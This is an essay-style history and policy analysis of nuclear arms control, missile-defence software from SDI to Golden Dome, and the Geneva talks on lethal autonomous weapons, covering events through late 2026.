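
### More warheads on the same number of missiles

By Potter's figures, the United States had 2,260 strategic launchers in 1970 and 2,142 in 1975, while its strategic warheads rose from roughly 4,000 to 8,500. The Soviet Union deployed its first land-based MIRVs around 1975. That year each country had about 2,200 warheads on land-based missiles, but by 1980 the Soviet total had reached 5,630 while the American total had not changed. More than 3,000 of the Soviet warheads were on 308 SS-18 missiles, which carried ten each. Western strategists thought these missiles could destroy 65 to 80 per cent of American silos with more than 1,000 warheads left over.

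By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. Multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) had less effect on the world total of nuclear warheads, because that total also includes battlefield weapons. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967, before MIRVs existed, and fell as the armed forces retired older weapons. But the world total rose from about 38,000 in 1970 to a peak of 70,000 in 1986, mainly because of the Soviet build-up.

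### The treaties that cut warheads

Limits on MIRVs themselves came slowly. At Vladivostok in 1974, the two governments agreed to limit each side to 1,320 launchers with MIRVs. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would also have limited them, but the Senate never approved it. START I, signed in July 1991, cut warheads to 6,000 for each side under its counting rules. It let inspectors look at the front of a missile and count its covered warheads, which neither government would have allowed in 1970. The treaty took effect on 5 December 1994, after an institutional lag of about 24 and a half years.

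START II, signed in January 1993, banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Russia's parliament did not approve it until 2000, and then only on condition that the United States kept to the ABM Treaty. In June 2002, a day after the United States withdrew from that treaty, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it, and the ban never took effect.

The United States retired its last ten-warhead Peacekeeper in 2005 and had reduced every Minuteman III to one warhead by 2014. Russia kept multiple warheads on many of its land-based missiles. New START, which took effect in February 2011, let each side choose how to distribute its warheads but limited it to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

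Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped the inspections and notifications. The State Department nevertheless estimated that Russia had not gone far above the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year. President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", according to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, but he made no formal reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

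The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes the current period as the first since 1972 without a treaty limit on strategic nuclear weapons. Strictly, no such limit was in force between 1977, when SALT I expired, and 1994, when a new treaty replaced it. Until 1986, though, the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to limits that had expired or had never taken effect, much as Putin proposed doing in 2025.

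### Since the expiry of New START

In the first week after New START expired, reports conflicted. Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, while Semafor (2026) reported in *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* that Trump had rejected an informal extension. Wolf (2026) wrote in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* that Russia said it would keep to the limits if the United States did. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the two countries' armed forces also agreed to reopen talks suspended since 2021.

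By 5 August none of this had led to a dialogue, and Moscow saw no point in making new proposals, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date and did not mention talks on cutting arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

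Semafor also reported in February that the US Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines, but gave no numbers. The United States could add warheads to its land-based Minuteman III missiles too, which carry one each but were designed for three, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Filling all 400 deployed missiles would add 800 warheads. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that analysts interviewed by Reuters expected that each side could add hundreds of warheads within a few years.

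The warheads for this already exist. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* estimated the American stockpile in February 2026 at about 3,700 warheads, with about 1,770 deployed and the rest in storage, as summarized in Topwar.ru's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026). Russia had about 4,300 and China over 600. The world total, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, was about 12,200 at the start of 2025, less than a fifth of the 1986 peak.

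### Can a first strike now succeed?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that computing is undermining second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. In their view, countries have protected those weapons mainly by hardening or hiding them, and accurate missiles defeat hardening. They estimated that an American land-based warhead had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74 per cent chance in 2017. For a submarine-launched warhead, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent. Two land-based warheads per silo would have left about 42 of 200 silos intact in 1985 and about 14 in 2017.

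Lieber and Press argued that better sensors also make weapons harder to hide. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud, drones can monitor roads, and computers can search the images quickly. Submarines are harder to find, though the United States tracked Soviet ones for long periods of the Cold War with the help of microphones on the seabed, and AI may improve such tracking. Lieber and Press thought small arsenals were the most exposed and warned that deep cuts could make a first strike easier.

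Their critics doubt that any president could rely on such an attack. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), had already argued that China could keep enough of its force safe, and that American efforts to threaten it would make escalation in a crisis more likely. Mobile missiles can move after a satellite has passed, and a country can build decoys or more launchers. The attacker also has to find nearly every missile. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile missiles, independently, it would miss five on average and destroy all of them only about once in 170 attempts.

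Much of the disagreement is about how much those five surviving missiles matter. If leaders fear losing even a few cities, a first strike that is 95 per cent successful is still a disaster, and more accuracy changes little. Several reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, on Brendan Green's book *The Revolution That Failed*, questioned whether a nuclear advantage matters once both sides have large forces. In *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016), Green and Austin Long explained that American officials thought it did, because they believed counterforce weapons deterred aggression and reassured allies. In the same volume, the Russian analysts Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argued that MIRVs made the rivalry costlier and more dangerous.

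The evidence favours the critics on Russia, which has hundreds of missiles on land and some at sea. Lieber and Press have a stronger case on smaller forces. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang modelled an American attack on China and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured. A government can respond to that weakness without believing that an attack is likely. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020 and expects it to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. In February 2026 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, cited that growth as the reason a new agreement without China was "impossible". China refuses to join because its arsenal is still much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

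## Missile defence and the limits of software, 1983–2026

A country that fears for its missiles can build more, hide them, or try to shoot down the attacker's. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics nicknamed Star Wars. It ran for ten years and cost $30 billion, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026), but never deployed a weapon. Computing does not always deliver better weapons, and in this case engineers could not build the computer-dependent defence that Reagan had ordered.

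### Half an hour to run a battle

Missile defence in space needed rockets and lasers, and software to direct them. The Pentagon's SDI office appointed a panel, the Eastport Study Group, whose *Summer Study 1985* (1985) divided a missile's flight into three phases.

| Phase | Length | The defence's task |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | A few minutes | Hit the missile while its engines burn and before it releases its warheads |
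| Midcourse | 20–30 minutes | Track about ten warheads from each missile through space and tell them from decoys |
| Terminal | As little as 40 seconds | Hit the remaining warheads as they re-enter the atmosphere |

The battle-management software had to detect the attack, calculate the trajectories, assign sensors and weapons to targets, determine whether each shot had worked and reassign the weapons if it had not. It had to keep doing this while the enemy attacked the system itself.

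The boost phase offered the best targets, because one hit would destroy all of a missile's warheads, but only weapons in orbit could reach the missile in time. The panel assumed that each armed satellite could hit targets up to 2,000 kilometres away and so cover about 2.5 per cent of the earth's surface. To keep 100 satellites within range of one missile field at all times, the United States would have needed about 4,000 in orbit.

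### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

In October 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published a plan for a separate programme called Strategic Computing. DARPA wanted to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and expected to spend $600 million on the programme in its first five years. The Army would get a driverless vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders direct a carrier group in battle. The plan described missile defence as an extreme case, in which commanders would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

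That prospect alarmed some critics. Kreitner (2025), in *A Warning From the Past About the Dangers of AI*, recalls two articles in *The Nation*. In 1983 Stan Norris, a researcher at the Center for Defense Information, wrote of such projects that "weapons have outrun politics". Two years later Paul Edwards, then a graduate student, argued that computers could never be trusted as nuclear guardians because their programmers cannot anticipate every situation.

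The machines fell well short of the plan. The Army's vehicle followed a road at walking pace in 1985 and reached about 20 kilometres an hour two years later, but shadows and changing light caused it to make errors, and DARPA ended the project. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the programme's total cost at about $1 billion over ten years. They credit it with advances in chips and parallel computers, but not with machine intelligence.

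### Parnas's argument

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, sat on the SDI office's panel on battle-management computing. He resigned by letter on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays, soon published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He did not object to military research in general, and he kept politics out of the essays.

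Parnas began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. A small change in the load on a bridge only slightly changes how far it bends, so engineers can test a few loads and trust the mathematics for those in between. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and it may work in one and fail completely in the next. Programmers therefore test a program, release it when they are finding new errors slowly enough, and correct it as people use it.

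Parnas thought the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) could not be made trustworthy. Programmers would have to make assumptions about how targets move and what they look like to a sensor, but the Soviet Union could change its warheads and decoys on the day of the attack. Nobody could know which of the system's own satellites and communication links would still be working. A realistic test would need a mass missile attack. Parnas had known programmers to fly out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and had heard of debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam, but SDI's software would be used in one war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for repairs.

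David Parnas thought better methods would not make software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) trustworthy. In 1977 the Navy had asked him to show what good methods could do by rewriting one of its programs. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. He expected little from artificial intelligence, which then often meant programs built from rules supplied by human experts, because no expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Mathematical proofs of correctness had worked only for programs of well under 500 lines. Even a complete proof would show only that a program met its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI.

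Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident the system would work, so the United States could not give up its nuclear deterrent. He did not claim that the system would certainly fail. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, objected in notes titled *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but it does not answer the point about specifications.

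### The case for a decentralised system

The rest of the panel, which took the name Eastport, agreed with some of this but thought suitable software was possible within several years if the designers made the whole system simpler. It thought software engineering was running into fairly inflexible limits. It also criticised SDI's contractors for designing the satellites and weapons first and treating battle management as an addition that would make up less than 5 per cent of the cost.

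The panel proposed that groups of satellites should fight largely on their own. Tight coordination, such as making sure that two weapons never fired at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 per cent in the cases the panel examined and made the software much harder to test. Without it, engineers could test a small part of the system and use the results to estimate how the whole would perform. The United States already judged the reliability of its own missiles this way. If 16 out of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners could expect about 80 per cent of the force to do so, without having to launch all of it.

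Multiplying the probabilities works only if the parts fail independently. Suppose 100 satellites each have a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, about five satellites fail and the defence is barely weakened. If all 100 run the same program, and it has a 5 per cent chance of containing a fatal error, there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole defence fails.

The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which supported SDI, favoured many small computers with separate software packages. Separate software helps less than it appears to, because programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor, then ran each version a million times. Different versions failed on the same inputs far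 more often than chance would explain.

### What Congress's advisers found

Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to assess the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The agency's report, *SDI* (1988), found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically, losing at least 90 per cent of its performance, the first and presumably only time it was used in a war. Large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many corrections. SDI officials replied that adequate testing would be possible, and that the armed forces had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's AEGIS air-defence system without testing them completely.

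By then the SDI office had settled for much less than Reagan's goal. It told the Office of Technology Assessment that it had never aimed at a leakproof shield. On very optimistic assumptions, the first phase might have been ready between 1995 and 2000. It would have destroyed between a few and a modest fraction of the Soviet warheads in a full attack, which officials hoped would make Soviet planners unsure of success.

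They also planned to reserve interceptors for the targets that were easiest to save. Suppose 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the rest, and the defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it chooses which warheads to intercept at random, about 312 targets survive. If it protects the targets facing one warhead first, then as many others as it can, 666 survive. The second method works only if computers can predict where every warhead is going, which requires some of the coordination that the Eastport panel had hoped to limit.

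In the Gulf War of 1991, a much smaller missile defence failed and was then improved. The Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia counted time in tenths of a second, and its computer stored a tenth with a tiny rounding error. After the battery had run continuously for 100 hours, its clock was off by a third of a second, long enough for a Scud missile to travel more than half a kilometre. On 25 February the battery looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong place, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the next day and could still protect others because the war lasted weeks.

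### How an unproven defence drives an arms race

A missile defence too weak to stop a first strike may still stop the retaliation. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival can shoot down 150. In a full attack, 850 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of them, only 100 remain, and the same defence might stop them all. The country therefore has reason to fear the system even if the rival's own experts distrust it. Because new missiles take a decade to build, the country cannot wait to see whether the system works before responding. MIRVs had been one such response to missile defence.

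Defences in space add another danger. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that most of the weapons would be able to destroy satellites before they were good enough to destroy missiles. If both countries had such systems in orbit, each might gain a great deal by being the first to attack the other's. The SDI office had not seriously studied this situation.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 was meant to prevent this kind of race. It allowed each side 100 interceptors at each of two sites, reduced to one site in 1974. It also prohibited the development, testing and deployment of space-based defences before anyone had built a space-based interceptor. The Soviet Union had begun installing interceptors around Moscow only in the late 1960s, so political institutions lagged behind ground-based defences by a few years at most.

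SDI strained the ABM Treaty. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading that allowed the United States to develop and test space defences using new technologies such as lasers. Senator Sam Nunn and others objected that this was not the treaty the Senate had approved. Congress refused to pay for tests that the traditional reading prohibited, and the treaty remained in force.

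### Did SDI help produce the INF Treaty?

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and nearly agreed to abolish all their ballistic missiles, and perhaps all their nuclear weapons, within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from SDI, and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty that December.

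The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It took effect in June 1988, about 12 years after the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, the missile that had most alarmed Western Europe. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile.

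Many of Reagan's officials believed that SDI brought about this success. They argued that Soviet leaders feared a contest in computing and electronics that they could not afford, so they offered cuts they had always refused. The opposite view is that SDI delayed the treaty, which became possible only when Gorbachev stopped worrying about SDI. Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, publicly urged him to stop linking the treaty to SDI, arguing that the Soviet Union could defeat such a defence cheaply.

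The order of events favours the second reading, as do the Soviet documents that Pavel Podvig examined in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017). He found that SDI seriously complicated the negotiations and was not decisive in advancing them, and that the Soviet Union responded by working on better missiles and anti-satellite weapons rather than copying SDI. Still, fear of SDI may have helped persuade Gorbachev to negotiate in 1985 and 1986, even if it then kept him from signing.

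### The end of the ABM Treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left on 13 June 2002. He wanted a defence against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iran. The United States has since placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The system has hit its target in a little over half of about 20 tests, and William Hartung, an analyst quoted in Reason, says those tests were much easier than a real attack.

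Forty-four interceptors could not blunt a Russian attack, but Russia planned for the larger defences that might follow. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They included Sarmat, a heavy missile that could attack over the South Pole, Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres at hypersonic speed, and two nuclear-powered weapons, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. Russia put Avangard into service in 2019. The missile defence may have been partly a pretext, since Russia needed to replace ageing Soviet missiles anyway. But Avangard grew out of a Soviet project of the late 1980s to defeat SDI, which was never built.

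### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence of the whole United States against missiles from any enemy, including Russia and China. He promised that this system, now called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be fully operational before he left office in January 2029. The Pentagon now says it will cost $185 billion and be fully operational in 2035.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system matching the Golden Dome order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in space accounting for some 70 per cent of the acquisition cost. The system would have 7,800 interceptor satellites, but a full Russian or Chinese attack could still overwhelm it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US budget watchdog estimates Golden Dome will cost $1.2 trillion*. The Pentagon's own estimate is not directly comparable. It covers a shorter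 period, and the Pentagon may be planning a smaller system, using money from other budgets, or both, according to Military Times' *Trump's Golden Dome missile shield estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which, because the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office.

In September General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a more modest goal. By 2028 Golden Dome should protect against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on the country's leaders, mostly by connecting the armed forces' existing weapons and sensors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Lasers and other new technology would follow by 2035. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that he has also said the space-based interceptors will not go into production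 if they prove unaffordable.

This time, Golden Dome has started with software. Its first two large tests, one of them in New Mexico in June 2026, checked the command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Nine companies are guiding the design of the command network, and officials stress "disaggregation", which resembles the Eastport panel's advice.

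Twelve companies hold contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop interceptors for space. They had passed a first round of ground tests by August, and flight tests are due to start in 2027. Around the beginning of December, the Pentagon dropped SpaceX and two others from the contest to write the software that will control the interceptors, because their results in the first round were too weak, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. Funding is also uncertain, as Trump asked for another $18 billion for 2027, but the Senate's Republican leader indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to provide it in the way he wanted.

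Russia and China warned in a joint statement in May 2025 that Golden Dome could undermine global stability. In late October 2026 China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile launched from earth, the first publicly known test of its kind, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*. Nobody outside China seems to know whether it hit. ETV Bharat's *Pentagon Says China Recently Tested Space Weapon* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has confirmed that China tested a space weapon, and that the Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing opposes an arms race in space. China launched the satellite in March 2026, and work on it may well have begun before Trump's order, so the test is weak evidence that China was responding to Golden Dome. No treaty now forbids such weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons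 in orbit but not interceptors that destroy a target by hitting it.

### Which of Parnas's objections still hold

Parnas did not expect 20 years of research to change his conclusion, and more than 40 have passed. His doubts about the size of the programming job are much less persuasive now that AI systems can write, test and correct large programs quickly. Proofs now also cover programs far longer than 500 lines. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating-system core with almost 9,000 lines of code, and AI can now help to write such proofs.

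The problem of unknown requirements remains because the enemy controls the missing information. A program trained on millions of simulated attacks may learn to recognise decoys better than any human expert, but the simulations contain only decoys that the defenders thought of. Parnas distrusted the rule-based AI of his day because nobody could tell when it would fail. Modern AI learns from examples instead of following rules written by experts, but it too can fail unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data.

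Testing has improved, though mostly for smaller defences. Israel and the United States have fired large numbers of interceptors at Iranian missiles, and engineers can learn from each attack before the next. They have no earlier mass attack with intercontinental missiles to learn from. AI weakens the third objection in a way that Parnas did not foresee, since a program might now find and correct an error during a 30-minute battle. But people would have no time to check the correction and could not test it under realistic conditions before relying on it.

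How much these objections matter depends on the goal. Parnas was judging a system that was supposed to make nuclear weapons obsolete, so even a small chance of total failure was too much. A defence against five North Korean missiles can be worth having if it usually works, and engineers can come closer to testing it realistically. AI has made the software for the shield that Trump ordered in 2025 easier to write, but there is little more reason to trust that it would work against a Russian attack.

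## Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks, 2014–2026

For decades, some small missile defences have fired without a human decision on each shot. In 1980 the US Navy began fitting ships with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun meant to destroy missiles that get past a ship's other defences. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, too little time for sailors to judge it and aim. In automatic mode, the gun's computer searches for fast objects coming towards the ship, picks the most threatening, fires, and corrects its aim by tracking its own shells. The crew switch it on and can order it to stop.

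The Phalanx is therefore an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human decision once activated. It follows fixed rules about speed and direction and does not need modern AI. It caused little controversy because it defends a small area of sea against objects that move like missiles, but it can still select the wrong target. In February 1991 the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

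Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine fall just short of the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person still selects the target. A pilot steers the drone by video, but jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone gets close. With "last-mile" guidance, software locks on to the image of the chosen target and steers the final approach. If engineers loaded software that could recognise a tank and let the drone search for one after it lost contact, the drone would become an autonomous weapon without looking any different from outside.

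### What is known about their use

That difficulty affects nearly every battlefield report. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that the first autonomous drone attack might already have happened in Libya, as the South China Morning Post's *A future with ‘killer robots’* noted. The panel said that retreating forces were attacked in 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, and that these weapons could strike without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any drone chose its own target or killed anyone in those attacks.

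The best-documented systems in Ukraine and Gaza leave at least one decision to a person. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, cites last-mile drones in Ukraine and the Israeli army's use of AI to draw up target lists in Gaza as examples of military AI. An officer approves the strike, so a target list is not an autonomous weapon. But an officer who approves names quickly, without checking them, adds little judgement, much like the staff at Strategic Air Command in 1980 who followed their checklist despite the evidence from the sensors.

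Even activists say that armies have used drones that strike fully autonomously in a few instances but have not deployed them widely, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, adds that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack. Armies have reason to withhold this information, since admitting that a machine chose the target could expose them to blame. Overstating a weapon's autonomy, however, may help its maker sell it.

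### Twelve years of talks

The talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. It now has 128 parties.

| Date | What the parties did |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | Held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons |
| December 2016 | Set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in November 2017 |
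| November 2019 | Endorsed 11 guiding principles |
| December 2021 | Failed to agree on negotiations and gave the group ten more days in 2022 |
| November 2023 | Asked the group to draft "elements of an instrument" by 2026 |
| September 2026 | Agreed on the elements in the expert group |
| November 2026 | Gave the group two more years to turn them into an instrument |

At first the parties could not agree on how to define autonomous weapons. More than 80 countries attended the 2017 meeting, where the United States called it "premature" to define them, according to VOA's *UN Panel Agrees to Move Ahead With Debate on 'Killer Robots'*. The next year France and Germany proposed a political declaration on the role of people in using such weapons. Russia was willing to accept it, Kommersant reported, but the meeting did not adopt it. The modest 2019 principles confirmed that international law applies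 to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

Support for binding rules on autonomous weapons grew much faster than the rules developed. In 2017, campaigners counted 22 countries in favour of a ban. By December 2021, 40 countries wanted new international law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), and by September 2026, 76 wanted to start negotiations. These counts measure different things, and Human Rights Watch (2025) had already counted more than 120 countries that supported negotiating a treaty. Part of the apparent growth since 2021 may therefore come from governments repeating in Geneva what they had said elsewhere.

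The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, and the final text tends to contain only what the most reluctant government will accept. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking negotiations in 2021. Parties can also use procedure to obstruct. Their annual meeting in 2025 skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

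The rule also ensures that any text adopted has the consent of the countries that build the weapons. Britain and Russia both called the convention the best place for the work. *The Guardian*'s report on the November conference, as summarised in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, says that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. That is true of restrictions on their use, the last of which dates from 1996, but the parties agreed a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions.

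### The elements of September 2026

The expert group finished its draft early on 5 September 2026. The draft describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, confirms that international humanitarian law (the law of war) applies, says that compliance requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described the weapons as combinations of arms and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

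The other countries gave up a good deal to get Russia and the United States to agree. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the text lost its references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. But the group's Dutch chairman told a preparatory meeting later that month that the measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

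The omission of design may matter most. An officer in the field can decide when and where to switch a weapon on, but can do little about how it recognises a target, which is what worries critics most. If the rules apply only to use, they take effect after the weapon's makers have decided how it does so.

### Who wanted what in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, and campaigners wanted a new protocol within a year. In October the United States had offered five years of work on a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan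 el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

The case for a treaty rests on three main concerns. An operator may not know what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when. It may be hard to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. The weapons are also fairly cheap, so armed groups and criminals could acquire them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target people directly. It would regulate the rest, so a Phalanx aimed at missiles could remain legal.

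Russia replied at the preparatory meeting that existing law was enough, that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It also argued that the weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States had similarly argued in 2017 that autonomous guidance could make bombs and missiles less likely to hit civilians. That may well be true of a guided weapon fired at a tank in open country, but it is less clear for a drone that searches a town for people who look like soldiers.

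Some governments also fear that an enemy will build the weapons they give up, another case of Jervis's security dilemma, and a rule that nobody can verify does little to reassure them.

Reports differ on where several countries stood. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those opposed to a binding law, but also says European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or were open to one. China's position is also ambiguous. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, but does not say what those conditions are.

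According to El Comercio's *Países abren la vía a un pacto de regulación mundial*, Russia obstructed the conference from the first day by objecting to observers, above all the European Union, and this forced delegates into informal sessions. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Americans, by contrast, looked for a text everyone could accept. As part of the final compromise, the parties agreed to "elaborate" because some countries would not agree to "negotiate", according to The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*.

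Under the new mandate, the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to develop, by consensus, an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that the option of a binding instrument is "still open; it's not closed".

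The mandate specifies what the talks should produce and by when, so it is more than another agreement to talk. But Russia and the United States can block that result in 2028 as easily as they could in 2026. Even if the parties adopt a protocol in 2028, it will take effect only after enough of them ratify it, which took almost three years for the convention's ban on blinding lasers. A binding limit before about 2030 looks unlikely.

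The institutional lag so far depends on which weapon it is measured from. It is 46 years from the first Phalanx, which few people want to ban, and about six years from the drones in Libya, if those were autonomous.

### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block it. On 2 December 2024, it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In its disarmament committee on 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States and Israel joined those three countries in voting against, and nine countries, including China, abstained.

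These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can start treaty negotiations and adopt a treaty without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. The United States, Russia and China all abstained or voted in favour of that treaty, but two of them openly oppose one on autonomous weapons.

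### Two earlier bans

The convention's parties have acted quickly at least once. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable laser for damaging soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was preparing to produce a laser weapon that could blind. On 13 October that year, at a review conference in Vienna, the parties banned lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban took effect on 30 July 1998, before any army had used such weapons widely.

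This was possible partly because Sweden and the Red Cross had campaigned against the lasers for years, and many officers disliked the idea of an enemy blinding their own troops. The Pentagon dropped its opposition in September 1995. Governments also gave up very little. The ban applies to a cruel, single-purpose weapon with few advantages over a rifle, and it left them free to use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors.

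Governments negotiated the ban on antipersonnel landmines outside the convention. In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on these mines but still allowed them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. They negotiated the final text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew its proposals when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, which took effect on 1 March 1999.

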